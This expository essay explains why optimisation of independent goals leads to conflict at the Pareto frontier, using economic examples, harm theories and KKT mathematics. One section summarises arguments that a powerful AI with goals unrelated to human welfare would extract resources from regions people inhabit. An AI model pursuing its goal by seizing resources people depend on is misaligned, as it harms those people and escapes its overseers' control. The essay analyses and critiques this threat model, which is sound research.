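# Why strong optimisation sets independent goals against each other at the Pareto frontier

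## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Two parties can come into conflict because both need the same limited resources, even if they disagree about nothing and wish each other no harm. Economists have studied such conflicts since the nineteenth century as part of the theory of exchange and bargaining. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use the same reasoning to argue that a powerful AI system whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare would still work against it. Both parties can gain at once while some of what they share is being wasted, but once no waste is left, one can gain only if the other loses.

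Suppose two workshops share a delivery of 100 tonnes of steel a month. One makes paperclips, a million to the tonne, and the other makes footbridges, which take ten tonnes each. Each owner wants to make as much of their own product as possible and doesn't care about the other's. In the first month each workshop uses 40 tonnes and the other 20 rust in the yard, so they make 40 million clips and four bridges. Then the owners put a roof over the yard and split the steel they save. Output rises to 50 million clips and five bridges, and neither owner had to consider what the other was making. But now all the steel is being used, so the ten tonnes for a sixth bridge would have to come from the clip-maker, who would make ten million fewer clips.

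### The terms

A party's *utility* is a number that measures how well an outcome serves that party's goal, with higher numbers for outcomes the party prefers. For the clip-maker, it can be the number of clips. Utility need not involve money. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of an economics textbook, uses "better off" to mean only that a person prefers the new outcome.

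The *feasible set* contains all the outcomes that the available resources and physical limits allow. If *c* is the number of clips in millions and *b* is the number of bridges, counting a half-built bridge as half, then the workshops' feasible set is every pair (*c*, *b*) for which *c* + 10*b* is at most 100.

A *Pareto improvement*, or joint gain, makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Roofing the yard was one, and would have been one even if all 20 tonnes had gone into bridges, since the clip-maker would have lost nothing.

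The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. Here it is the line *c* + 10*b* = 100, which runs from 100 million clips and no bridges to ten bridges and no clips. An outcome on the frontier can still be bad or unfair. In CORE Econ's example, a distribution of food that leaves some people starving is on the frontier as long as someone enjoys, even a little, all the food that the starving do not get. A point on the frontier can also be worse for one party than a point off it. The bridge-maker would rather have the leaking yard and four bridges than a month in which all the steel becomes clips.

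In a *constant-sum game* the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, and the game is *zero-sum* when that total is zero. The workshops' situation as a whole is not constant-sum, because they used 80 tonnes in total before the roof and 100 after it. Once the rust has gone, however, they are disputing a fixed 100 tonnes, and that dispute is constant-sum. This constant total depends on counting in tonnes, and the payoffs along a frontier need not have one. CORE Econ describes a game in which two farmers each choose between a harmless method of pest control and a pesticide. If both choose the harmless method they get 3 each, and if both spray they get 2 each; if only one sprays, that farmer gets 4 and the other gets 1. Every outcome except the one where both spray lies on the frontier, and the totals there are 6, 5 and 5. Moving from one of these outcomes to another always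 leaves one farmer worse off, even though the total is not the same across the frontier.

### The argument in six steps

Two goals are *independent* when knowing how well an outcome serves one gives no information about how well it serves the other. *Strong optimisation* is a search powerful enough to find and take nearly every available improvement in its objective.

1. Two independent goals draw on the same limited means.
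2. More of those means always serves each goal better.
3. Optimisation is strong enough to use up the joint gains.
4. So any further gain for one goal is a loss for the other.
5. The agents who hold the goals keep pushing for further gains.
6. So agents with unrelated goals become opponents.

Only step 4 is mathematics. It follows from the definition of the frontier, since a gain for one side without a loss to the other would be a Pareto improvement. The other steps are claims about the world, except step 6, which is a conclusion that depends on such claims.

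The definition alone produces no conflict, which is why steps 1 and 2 matter. In another of CORE Econ's games, two farmers choose between rice and cassava, and the outcome in which each grows a different crop gives both of them 6, more than either could get from any other outcome. The frontier is then a single point. Step 4 is still true there, but it creates no conflict because neither farmer can do any better. The workshops would have no conflict either if the clip-maker had orders for only 30 million clips and the bridge-maker a contract for only five bridges, because 80 tonnes of steel would cover both. Conflict also requires that the steel is finite, that its supply does not outgrow demand, and that neither owner ever has enough.

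Strong optimisation in step 3 has to include some way of striking bargains, or else a single optimiser that controls all the resources, because agents who each optimise perfectly on their own can miss gains that an exchange would bring. The two farmers with the pesticide each do best by spraying, whatever the other does, so they finish at 2 each when 3 each was available. The 2023 paper *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example where the waste is harder to see. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and either can spend on Alice's goal or on Bob's. Alice's goal gains one unit of utility for every unit that anyone spends on it. Bob's has diminishing returns: if one person spends *r* on it, it gains √(2*r*). When each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.2. This outcome is not on the frontier, even though both used all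 their resources. If Alice instead spends 2.5 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends 2.5 on hers, Alice still gets 10 and Bob gets 2√5, about 4.5, because the first units Alice spends on Bob's goal add far more to it than the last units Bob was spending.

The literature on AI is divided over steps 5 and 6, which concern what agents want and how they treat one another. Much of it starts from *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some things, such as resources and survival, are useful for almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue such things from the much stronger claim that they would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. The first claim does not imply the second. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that scenarios that put AI systems on a "collision course" with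 people tend to assume a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas biological intelligence is organised differently. An agent with many inconsistent values might not pursue any one goal for long.

"Opponents" can also mean several things, from rival bidders at an auction to warring armies. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) expects conflicts of interest wherever many AI agents with individual objectives meet limited resources, but its examples are appointment slots and bidding opportunities, and its remedies are allocation caps and priority queues. To show that agents would be opponents in the way armies are, one needs a further argument that a side benefits from harming the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds a "non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal, and leaves open when disempowering *other* agents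 is one too.

### The argument applied to AI

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, expressed the AI version mathematically. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. An agent's pool of resources determines which actions it can take in each region, and those actions can use up resources or produce more. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it picks the feasible strategy with the highest utility. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if no change there alters its utility.

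Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy for such an agent includes extracting resources from that region if two conditions hold. Extraction must yield more resources than it uses, and the gain must make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without any outside resources. A strategy that leaves the region untouched can do no better than the best result without those resources, and the agent has a feasible strategy that beats it.

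A toy model in the same paper illustrates the result. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, where X stands for disorder. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, with a different weight for each region. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently leaves an X and yields one unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If one region has a weight of zero, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as that region has cells, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells, or all but one. If the agent does care about the region, it still fills it with 1s and burns what it cannot use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares then suppose that people live in the region and have preferences about its state. Those preferences are unlikely to be satisfied, because they are complicated and independent of the agent's, and the agent drives the region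 to an extreme.

This is a version of the workshops in which only one party optimises, and the inhabitants lose without having done anything. Step 6 therefore needs only one optimising agent, provided the other party has something to lose. The model also allows for cooperation, since the agent trades whenever trade brings in more than taking by force, but this is less likely when the other party is much weaker. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no realistic system can literally maximise expected utility, that their agent stands outside the world it acts on, and that other agents enter the model only as things whose behaviour it can predict. The theorems establish what such a maximiser would do, but how closely any actual system resembles one is an empirical question.

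### Where the ideas come from

The mathematics is much older than computing. The economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), considered two self-interested people whose utilities, *P* and *Π*, both depend on two quantities, *x* and *y*, which they have agreed to change only by mutual consent. He asked where they would stop. His answer was a point from which, whatever small step one takes, the two utilities do not rise together: one rises while the other falls. He called the set of such points the *contract curve*, and gave its equation, in modern notation, as

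(∂*P*/∂*x*)(∂*Π*/∂*y*) − (∂*P*/∂*y*)(∂*Π*/∂*x*) = 0.

The equation holds where the directions in which the two people would most like to move lie along the same line. Edgeworth noted that this is necessary but not sufficient for them to come to rest. If the directions are the same, both people will happily move on together, so they stop only where the directions are opposite.

Edgeworth's illustration was Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, with wages and labour as the two quantities. If a contract is picked at random, both men can usually gain by changing it. On the contract curve, no change benefits both, because Friday wants to move along it towards more pay and less work and Crusoe wants to move the other way. The usable stretch of the curve ends, on each side, at the contract that leaves one of the men no better off than having no contract. Both men want a contract between those ends, but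 bargaining alone cannot settle which one. Edgeworth called this "deadlock, undecidable opposition of interests". He thought that competition, which Crusoe and Friday lack, would resolve it, since each additional buyer and seller narrows the range of possible contracts until, in a perfect market, the terms are fully determined.

Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian engineer who became an economist, developed the idea while trying to show that free competition served society best. His first attempt, in 1894, added up the satisfactions of different people. According to *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto* (Mornati, 2013), two colleagues objected that one person's satisfaction cannot be added to another's. Pareto's revised proof looked only at whether each person gained or lost. If everyone gains from a change, society should go further in that direction, but if some gain and others lose, their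 satisfactions can't be added up to settle the matter. The frontier argument doesn't need such a sum either, because we can see that the two owners' interests conflict without deciding how many paperclips are worth a bridge.

In his best-known definition, which dates from 1906 and is reprinted in Ehrgott's *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization* (2012), Pareto wrote that society is at a maximum when any small move away from its position is necessarily agreeable to some people and disagreeable to others. This is slightly too strict for the workshops, because their owners could always waste a tonne of steel and both be worse off. Under the modern definition, an outcome is optimal if no feasible alternative, near or far, would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Ehrgott traces the phrase "Pareto optimum" to the economist Ian Little in 1950; mathematicians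 took up Pareto's name later still. How people can gain together yet disagree over dividing the gains remains a standard topic in economics, and CORE Econ's *Unit 5 Property and power* covers it under the heading of mutual gains and conflict.

### Which way along the frontier?

Justin Shovelain's short forum post *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, published on 14 January 2020, uses these ideas to describe how the world changes over time. "Moloch" is a nickname for failures of coordination that leave everyone worse off. Shovelain plotted the state of the world as a point on a graph with an axis for each thing someone is trying to maximise. The point's likely path is up and to the right while there are joint gains, then sideways along the frontier once they run out. A well-conducted job negotiation follows this path. Employer and candidate first look for changes that suit them both,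 and as these become scarce they turn to items such as salary, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The frontier may also move, and this description holds only if the parties approach it much faster than it moves.

Shovelain then labelled one axis "humanity's ultimate values" and the other "competitiveness", meaning success at things like politics, war and profit, and concluded that the world would slide along the frontier until competitiveness was at its maximum. In the comments, Ozzie Gooen asked why. Another commenter pointed out that nothing in the model determines which way the world moves. It could equally slide towards human values, or back and forth, and if so the practical task is to influence its direction or push the frontier outwards. The post's author agreed that the direction came from outside the model, from using "competitiveness" to mean whatever tends to spread and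 survive. The six steps therefore predict a contest between the goals but not its winner, just as Edgeworth declined to say which contract Crusoe and Friday would sign.

A commenter called toonalfrink raised a different doubt in the thread under Shovelain's post, suggesting that perhaps nobody is ever at the frontier once one counts every variable. Two workshops that waste no steel may still be venting furnace heat that could warm the houses next door. Using that heat would be a real joint gain, but it would not produce a sixth bridge. Another reader, landfish, questioned whether the axes are independent, since competitive pressure and the common good sometimes align, as they do in many markets, and it would be odd if they had no connection at all. Shovelain accepted that they need not be fully independent, but maintained that a large part of each is unrelated to the other.

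## What it means for two goals to be independent

Landfish and Shovelain may not have disagreed, because people call goals "independent" in at least three senses. The first is that the goals have separate content, as when one owner's goal depends only on the number of clips and the other's only on the number of bridges. The second is that the goals are *uncorrelated*, meaning that their scores have a correlation of 0 over some collection of outcomes. Correlation runs from −1, when one score falls in exact proportion as the other rises, to 1, when both rise together in exact proportion. The third sense is geometric. If each thing that can vary has its own axis, an outcome is a point, and each goal improves fastest from that point in some direction, called its *gradient*. Goals are independent in this sense when their gradients are at right angles, so that a small step in the best direction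 for one makes almost no difference to the other.

### How the three senses come apart

The workshops' goals have separate content, and their gradients are at right angles on a graph of clips against bridges because each points along its own axis. Their correlation, though, depends on which outcomes one counts, even when what the owners want stays the same. If every combination of up to 100 million clips and up to ten bridges were possible and equally likely, the correlation would be 0. But 100 tonnes of steel is enough for only half of those combinations, and over that half the correlation is −0.5. Along the frontier it is −1. If the owners always split the steel evenly while the size of the delivery varied from month to month, it would be +1.

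The six steps treat two goals as independent if one goal's score gives no information about the other's. This definition also requires a set of outcomes. The natural set is every outcome one can describe, whether or not the available means can achieve it. Some experiments with simulated agents create this kind of independence by drawing each agent's rewards separately at random.

Two goals can depend on the same variable and still be uncorrelated. Suppose a dial turns from −1 to 1 and every setting *x* is equally likely. One person wants *x* to be as high as possible, so their score is *x*. Another wants the dial to be far from the middle, and their score is *x*². The correlation between the scores is 0, yet the first score determines the second. The two people agree about which way to turn the dial when it is right of the middle and disagree when it is left of the middle.

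Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin (2025), in *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships*, warn that objectives in planning problems such as nurse rosters and delivery routes can look independent overall when they are not. They measure correlation by comparing solutions two at a time and counting how often two objectives rank them the same way. In one example, the overall figure suggests independence, but the objectives conflict over one half of the range and improve together over the other. Checking objectives in pairs can also miss a conflict among three. In another example, with 19 solutions, no two objectives are strongly correlated, but no solution scores above 50 on all three.

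Defining independence by right angles has a different weakness, because the angle between two gradients depends on the units. The goals *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* have gradients at right angles. If *x* is measured in centimetres instead of metres, while *y* keeps its units, the angle becomes about 179 degrees, although neither the goals nor the outcomes have changed.

Machine learning researchers still use the angle when they train one model on several tasks. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a paper on predicting molecular properties, treats a positive cosine of the angle between two tasks' gradients as synergy, a negative one as conflict and one near zero as independence. The paper adds that both gradients must come from the same molecules. In an experiment that split one dataset's compounds into separate groups,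 the gradients became a steadily worse guide to how the tasks were related as the overlap shrank. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports average cosines of 0.002 for two pairs of tasks and concludes that such tasks do not help each other in training. For a third pair, hardness and electrical resistivity, the cosine was slightly negative, which fits the paper's finding that joint training could make predictions worse.

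### When each goal has its own resources

Goals that are independent in any of these senses conflict only when a constraint ties them together. Suppose the bridge-maker switches from steel to timber, and each month brings enough timber for ten bridges. Every combination of up to 100 million clips and up to ten bridges is now feasible, and the frontier shrinks to a single point, 100 million clips and ten bridges, where each owner has as much as they could have had alone. Engineers call a point where every objective reaches its own best value the *ideal objective vector*. *A Practical Guide to Optimizing Industrial Thermal Spraying through Comparative Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes it as generally unattainable when the objectives conflict. Here both owners can reach it, and each can optimise as hard as they like without hindering the other, which is the first way the argument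 can fail.

The economist Lionel Robbins included the missing condition in his definition of economics. In *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he argued that people have to choose between ends only when the means are limited and have alternative uses. The manna that fell from heaven may have been scarce, but if nobody could exchange it or keep it for later, there was nothing to economise. Likewise, if steel is good only for clips and timber only for bridges, making clips doesn't take material away from building bridges. Abundance also removes the conflict, which is why one person's breathing doesn't normally leave others short of air. Pinheiro and colleagues suggest checking whether independent objectives depend on different decisions, because a planner could then solve for each objective separately.

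Complete separation is hard to maintain, though, because one shared bottleneck brings the conflict back. Suppose both workshops deliver with the same lorry, which carries ten million clips or one bridge per trip. Delivering the full output takes 20 trips a month. If the lorry can make only 15, shipping all 100 million clips leaves room for five bridges, and shipping all ten bridges leaves room for 50 million clips. The frontier is again a line, though a shorter one. Time is such a bottleneck for everyone. Robbins gives the example of someone who would like to be both a philosopher and a mathematician but cannot learn fast enough to do both completely in one lifetime.

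Trade can also stop two parties' resources from being separate, since the clip-maker can use timber as soon as someone will swap it for steel. Technology can do the same. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy model, the agent burns a region it doesn't care about for energy. Whether resources are separate therefore depends on what each party can do with them, and a more capable agent is likely to find more uses for the same resources.

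### Choosing one option out of a thousand

Two parties may also have to share a decision. Suppose only one of 1,000 options can happen. Each option has a score for A and a score for B, and every score is a separate random number between 0 and 1. If A chooses, A takes the option with the highest score for A, which averages 0.999. B's score for that option averages 0.5, the same as for an option picked at random. A has ignored B's scores, whereas an enemy of B would have picked B's worst option, which averages 0.001. Only the choice is scarce, so if A and B could each have their own option, both would average 0.999.

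Now remove every option that is worse for both parties than some other option. On average about 7.5 of the 1,000 remain. To see why, line the options up by A's score, highest first. The first option stays, because no other is better for A. The second stays only if it is better for B than the first, which has a probability of 1/2. The third stays only if it is the best of the first three for B, which has a probability of 1/3, and so on down the line. The expected number left is

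1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.49,

which is called the 1,000th *harmonic number*. Baryshnikov (2007), in *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes*, gives this as the standard result for points scattered evenly over a square. The scores do not have to be spread evenly. As Ilienko and Jin (2026) point out in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, any independent scores on a continuous scale give the same answer, since only their order matters.

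On the short list, an option with a higher score for A always has a lower score for B, because any option that another beat on both scores would have been removed. The two scores are therefore perfectly opposed among the seven or eight options on the list, even though they were unrelated across the original 1,000.

Statisticians call this kind of selection effect *Berkson's paradox*, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using hospital patients. A patient who doesn't have diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, such as an inflamed gallbladder. Among patients, the two conditions can therefore seem to exclude each other even if they are unrelated in the wider population. A gentler filter has the same effect on the 1,000 options. About 125 of them have scores that add up to more than 1.5, and within that group the correlation between A's score and B's is −0.5, because an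 option that is mediocre for A has to be excellent for B to exceed that total. In a medical study such a correlation is an error that researchers should correct, but the trade-off between A and B is real because the options that would be better for both do not exist.

The length of the short list depends on the constraint. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (Hwang and Tsai, 2010) compares independent scores with scores that share a budget. If A's score and B's cannot add up to more than 1, as with the workshops' steel, the expected number of undominated options among *n* is approximately √(π*n*) − 1. That is about 55 out of 1,000, compared with 7.5 for independent scores, and about 1,770 out of a million, compared with 14. Baryshnikov shows that the number stops growing with *n* when the feasible set comes to a corner that is best for both parties and sharper than a right angle.

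Adding more parties also lengthens the list of undominated options, because an option must do better on more scores to dominate another. With 1,000 options and independent scores, about 29 are undominated for three parties and about 76 for four. Ilienko and Jin find the number of parties at which almost no options are dominated. For 1,000 options, that number is about 20, at which only one option is dominated on average. Nearly every option is then on the frontier, including many that are mediocre for everyone, so a group can be on the frontier without having optimised anything.

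### Harm compared with what?

When A chooses, B scores 0.5 on average, and whether that counts as a loss depends on the comparison. A random pick would give B the same average, while B's own best option would give B about 1. The option with the highest combined score would give each of them about 0.98. B may also have lost or gained compared with its score before the choice. If B started at 0.9, A's choice leaves B worse off nine times in ten and lowers B's score by 0.4 on average. If B started at 0.2, the same choice leaves B better off four times in five.

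Philosophers disagree about which comparison defines harm. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, calls counterfactual accounts dominant. They count something as harmful to you only when you would have fared better had it never happened. To apply this to B, we need to know what would have happened if A had not chosen. If B would have chosen instead, B has lost a great deal, but if dice would have decided, B has lost nothing on average. In another case, the clip-maker takes the bridge-maker's timber an hour before a furniture-maker would have taken it. The bridge-maker would have been no better off without the theft, so on a simple counterfactual account the theft did not harm them.

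Other accounts use different baselines. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, compares a person's situation with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, defends a comparison with how well off the person was before, and *What it means for an event to harm* combines this kind of historical baseline with the requirement that the event caused the change. On still other accounts, being badly off is itself a harm, without any comparison, so a score of 0.5 might be harmful to B even if B had started lower.

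The comparison with the present matters most for predicting conflict, because people usually defend what they already have. A party that is already better off than it would be by chance will probably end up worse off when someone else's choice ignores its interests. Nearly all living things are in this position, since almost any random rearrangement of the matter in a body would kill it.

B's score can fall in this way even when many options would improve both scores. Suppose the present state scores 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. About 50 of the 1,000 options would then score higher for both, but the option that scores highest for A has only a one in ten chance of being among them.

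## Why no shared improvement is left at the frontier

A and B had to choose one of 1,000 fixed options. Two parties who share steel, money or working hours can divide them much more finely, so they can also look for a small adjustment that would leave both better off. They are *locally opposed* if each can still gain from some small feasible change, but every such change that helps one hurts the other. Proving that this happens at the frontier requires only the two goals' gradients and a way to include the limit on what the parties share.

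### Which small steps help both

A goal's gradient is an arrow that points in the direction of fastest improvement, and its length is the rate of improvement in that direction. For a small step in any direction, the rate is the gradient's length multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the step, as Bosman explains in *On Gradients and Hybrid Evolutionary Algorithms for Real-Valued Multi-Objective Optimization* (2012). The cosine is positive below 90 degrees and negative above, so a small enough step helps the goal if it is less than 90 degrees from the gradient and hurts it if the angle is wider.

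We assume for now that every small step is feasible. If the angle between A's gradient and B's is less than 180 degrees, the direction halfway between them is less than 90 degrees from each. A small step in that direction helps both parties, so the outcome is not on the frontier. At a frontier point, the two gradients must therefore point in opposite directions, unless one of them is zero. When they do, every small step that helps one party hurts the other.

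*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) gives an example with one variable, *θ*. One objective is to minimise ½*θ*², which is lowest at *θ* = 0, and the other is to minimise ½(*θ* − 1)², which is lowest at *θ* = 1. At *θ* = ½ the slopes are ½ and −½, so they cancel, though neither objective is at its minimum. Everywhere between 0 and 1 the slopes have opposite signs, though they are equal in size only at ½, so moving *θ* slightly in either direction improves one objective and worsens the other. Outside that range the slopes have the same sign, and moving *θ* towards the range improves both.

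The angle between two gradients usually depends on the units, as the goals *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* showed. But an angle of 180 degrees stays the same in any units, because one gradient is still a negative multiple of the other.

### Adding the resource limit

Suppose A and B share 100 tonnes of steel. A gets *x* tonnes and values them at √*x*, while B gets *y* tonnes and values them at √*y*, so both have diminishing returns. As with the two workshops, the gradients are at right angles everywhere, even when all the steel is in use. Moving in the direction halfway between them, which gives each more steel, would always help both. Only the 100-tonne limit rules out that move, so we have to represent the limit with its own vector alongside the two gradients.

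Write the limit as *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − 100, which must not be greater than zero. Its gradient, ∇*g*, points towards using more steel. At every frontier point there are numbers λ_A, λ_B and μ, none of them negative and not all zero, such that

λ_A ∇*A* + λ_B ∇*B* = μ ∇*g*  and  μ*g* = 0.

Here ∇*A* and ∇*B* are the gradients of the two goals, and λ_A and λ_B are their weights. μ measures how strongly the steel limit constrains the choice. The second equation allows μ to be above zero only when *g* = 0, meaning no steel is left over. If some steel is spare, μ is zero and the first equation reduces to the earlier case, in which the weighted gradients must cancel.

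The proof starts with an argument by contradiction, which *Generalized Karush-Kuhn-Tucker Conditions in Variational and Set-Valued Analysis* (2019) gives for a single goal. Suppose all the steel is in use and some direction is less than 90 degrees from each of ∇*A*, ∇*B* and −∇*g*, which points towards using less steel. A small enough step in that direction would be feasible and help both parties, so the outcome could not be on the frontier. Therefore no such direction exists at a frontier point.

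The last step is to show that the three arrows then cancel. Let *p* be the shortest of their weighted averages. If *p* had non-zero length, moving slightly from *p* towards any of the arrows would give another weighted average, which can't be shorter than *p*, so each arrow would have to be less than 90 degrees from *p*. Moving in the direction of *p* would then help A, help B and save steel, which is impossible at a frontier point. So *p* has zero length, and the weights that produce it are λ_A, λ_B and μ.

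Forbidding negative weights rules out the case that Edgeworth's equation let in, where both people want to move the same way.

Mathematicians call this the *Fritz John condition*. The *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker condition* is stricter because it also requires at least one goal to have non-zero weight. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, note that Karush discovered the stricter condition independently of Kuhn and Tucker, who also included a version for several goals. John's condition can hold with zero weight on every goal, and then, as *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) points out, it carries no information about them. This can happen simply because of how the limit is written. The formula (*x* + *y* − 100)³ ≤ 0 allows the same outcomes as *x* + *y* − 100 ≤ 0, but its gradient is zero wherever the steel runs out, so λ_A = λ_B = 0 and μ = 1 satisfy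 the condition there whatever A and B want. The usual safeguard is to require that the gradients of the limits in force be linearly independent, which means that none is a linear combination of the others. With one limit, this only requires a non-zero gradient, which *x* + *y* − 100 has.

### What the next gain costs

Suppose A has 30 tonnes of steel and B has 20, leaving 50 tonnes unused. Their values are about 5.48 and 4.47. Because some steel is unused, μ is zero, so A's and B's gradients would have to cancel for this to be a frontier point. They are at right angles, so they cannot cancel, and this is not a frontier point. Giving A another 34 tonnes and B another 16 raises their values to 8 and 6.

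At (64, 36) all the steel is in use. One more tonne would add about 1/16 to A's value or 1/12 to B's, so the condition becomes λ_A/16 = μ = λ_B/12. If the two weights add up to 1, then λ_A = 4/7, λ_B = 3/7 and μ = 1/28. Raising A's value from 8 to 8.1 takes 65.61 tonnes, which leaves B with 34.39 tonnes and lowers its value from 6 to about 5.86.

The number μ measures how much one extra tonne would raise the weighted total, (4/7)√*x* + (3/7)√*y*. The increase is about 1/28, whoever receives the tonne. In 1951, Kuhn and Tucker suggested interpreting such multipliers as prices for a producer who makes one commodity from several others, with one multiplier for each input.

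Along the frontier the two values satisfy *A*² + *B*² = 100, a quarter of a circle, and each small gain for A costs B about *A*/*B* times as much. The cost climbs steeply towards A's end of the curve:

| Steel for A | Steel for B | A's value | B's value | B's loss if A gains 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.16 | 9.49 | 0.03 |
| 36 | 64 | 6.00 | 8.00 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0.10 |
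| 64 | 36 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 0.14 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 98.01 | 1.99 | 9.90 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

A's last gain of 0.1 takes everything B has. Diminishing returns make B's loss larger for each further gain to A, because A needs more steel for the same gain and B loses more from each tonne as B's supply shrinks.

How much B loses depends on how one measures value. If each party counted tonnes, as the two workshops in effect do, B would lose the same amount for each tonne A gained, anywhere on the frontier. Changing the scale changes a gradient's length but not its direction, so B loses on either scale. The game as a whole is not zero-sum, since both parties gained in moving from (30, 20) to (64, 36).

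### Fewer steps help both near the frontier

Two villages 2 kilometres apart are planning a shared well, and each wants it as close as possible. Each village's gradient points from the proposed site straight towards that village. If the site is far out in the countryside, the two directions are almost the same, so the villages agree about which way to move the well. The frontier is the straight line between the villages, where the two directions are opposite.

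The directions in which moving the site slightly helps one village fill a half-circle centred on that village's gradient. If the two gradients are *θ* degrees apart, the half-circles overlap in a wedge 180 − *θ* degrees wide, so a small step in a random direction helps both villages with probability (180 − *θ*)/360. The table shows the site moving inwards along a line that meets the frontier at its midpoint.

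| Distance from the frontier | Angle between the gradients | Chance that a small random step helps both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 11° | 47% |
| 1 km | 90° | 25% |
| 268 m | 150° | 8.3% |
| 87 m | 170° | 2.8% |
| 0 | 180° | 0 |

The formula also holds with more than two variables, because only the part of a step that lies in the plane of the two gradients affects either goal. In *Gradient-Based Multiobjective Optimization with Uncertainties*, Peitz and Dellnitz (2016) describe the case of any number of goals, where the directions that improve all of them form a cone that narrows near the frontier.

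Unrelated goals with many variables are likely to start near the 25% row. Random directions in many dimensions tend to be at right angles, as *Pushing the Limits of the Reactive Affine Shaker Algorithm to Higher Dimensions* (2025) illustrates with 10,000 random trials. With 1,000 variables, about 97% of pairs are between 86 and 94 degrees apart. The steps have to be small, though. The same paper describes a search for a single goal that tries a random step and, if that fails, its reverse. On an even slope one of the two always succeeds, but real slopes curve, and in many dimensions the chance of success is negligible unless the steps are short.

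In the steel example, by contrast, A's and B's gradients remain at right angles, so the share of random steps that help both stays at a quarter until the last spare tonne is used, then drops to zero. The parties can use a shrinking share of helpful steps as a warning that the frontier is near when the conflict is over where to put one thing, like the well, but not when it comes from a limit that neither notices until they reach it.

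When a search can measure the goals' gradients and no limit is in force, the shortest weighted average of those gradients is a direction that improves every goal, unless its length is zero. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) builds its steps this way, and machine learning researchers use related methods to train one model on several tasks. Bosman adds that this average is usually one of infinitely many directions that improve every goal. The methods of Fliege and Svaiter, in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, also don't require anyone to decide beforehand how much each goal matters. Where limits apply, a planner can look for the feasible step that makes the smallest gain across the goals as large as possible, and stop when that gain is zero. *A Scalable Min-Max Multi-Gradient Descent Method for Multi-Objective Transportation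 Problems* (2025) uses a test of this kind.

Progress can be slow near the frontier. In *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) use the length of that shortest average to measure how far the gradients are from cancelling. They prove that, for a broad class of methods, the smallest length reached in *T* steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*, so a guarantee ten times as tight takes 100 times as many steps. Errors in the measured gradients also matter more near the frontier. If the measured gradients are 170 degrees apart, the wedge of directions that help both goals is 10 degrees wide. If each measurement could be out by 6 degrees, no direction is certain to help both goals, and Peitz and Dellnitz can no longer guarantee a joint improvement.

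### Frontier points as weighted sums

Multiplying the weights at (64, 36) by seven gives 4 and 3. At that point 4*A* + 3*B* is 50, and no other division of the steel gives a higher total. An even split gives 49.5, and a split of 36 tonnes for A and 64 for B gives 48.

The same is true of every frontier point if the set of feasible value pairs is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible pairs contains only feasible pairs. The pairs that are better for both parties than the frontier point form a quadrant that doesn't overlap the feasible set, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. The slope of that line gives the weights. In the steel example, diminishing returns make the set convex, so A and B end up exactly where a single optimiser with the goal 4*A* + 3*B* would have put them, although neither has that goal and nobody need have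 chosen the weights 4 and 3.

The converse holds without convexity. An outcome that maximises a weighted sum with both weights above zero is on the frontier, because any Pareto improvement would raise the sum. If one weight is zero, the outcome may be only *weakly* Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for everyone, but one may still be better for someone and worse for nobody. *KKT conditions for optimization with generalized invex fuzzy functions* (2026) distinguishes this from full Pareto optimality. For example, if only A's goal has any weight and A can use only 30 tonnes, letting the other 70 rust still maximises the sum.

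Emmerich and Deutz show how weighted sums fail without convexity. Suppose someone wants to enclose as large a rectangular field as possible with as little fence as possible. For any length of fence, a square encloses the most area, so every square is on the frontier. If each field is scored as half its area minus half its fence, the score's slopes with respect to length and width are both zero only for a square with sides of 2, which scores −2. That square is not a maximum, because a field with sides of 0 scores 0 and one with sides of 10 scores 30. Other positive weights fail in the same way, because area grows with the square of the side and fence only in proportion to it.

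A list of options can have the same gap. Suppose A and B have three options. The first gives A 10 and B nothing, the second gives A nothing and B 10, and the third gives them 4 each. The third is on the frontier, but any weighted sum ranks one of the others above it. If they could toss a coin to choose between the first two, each would expect 5, and the third option would no longer be on the frontier.

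### Satisfied wants, corners and whole bridges

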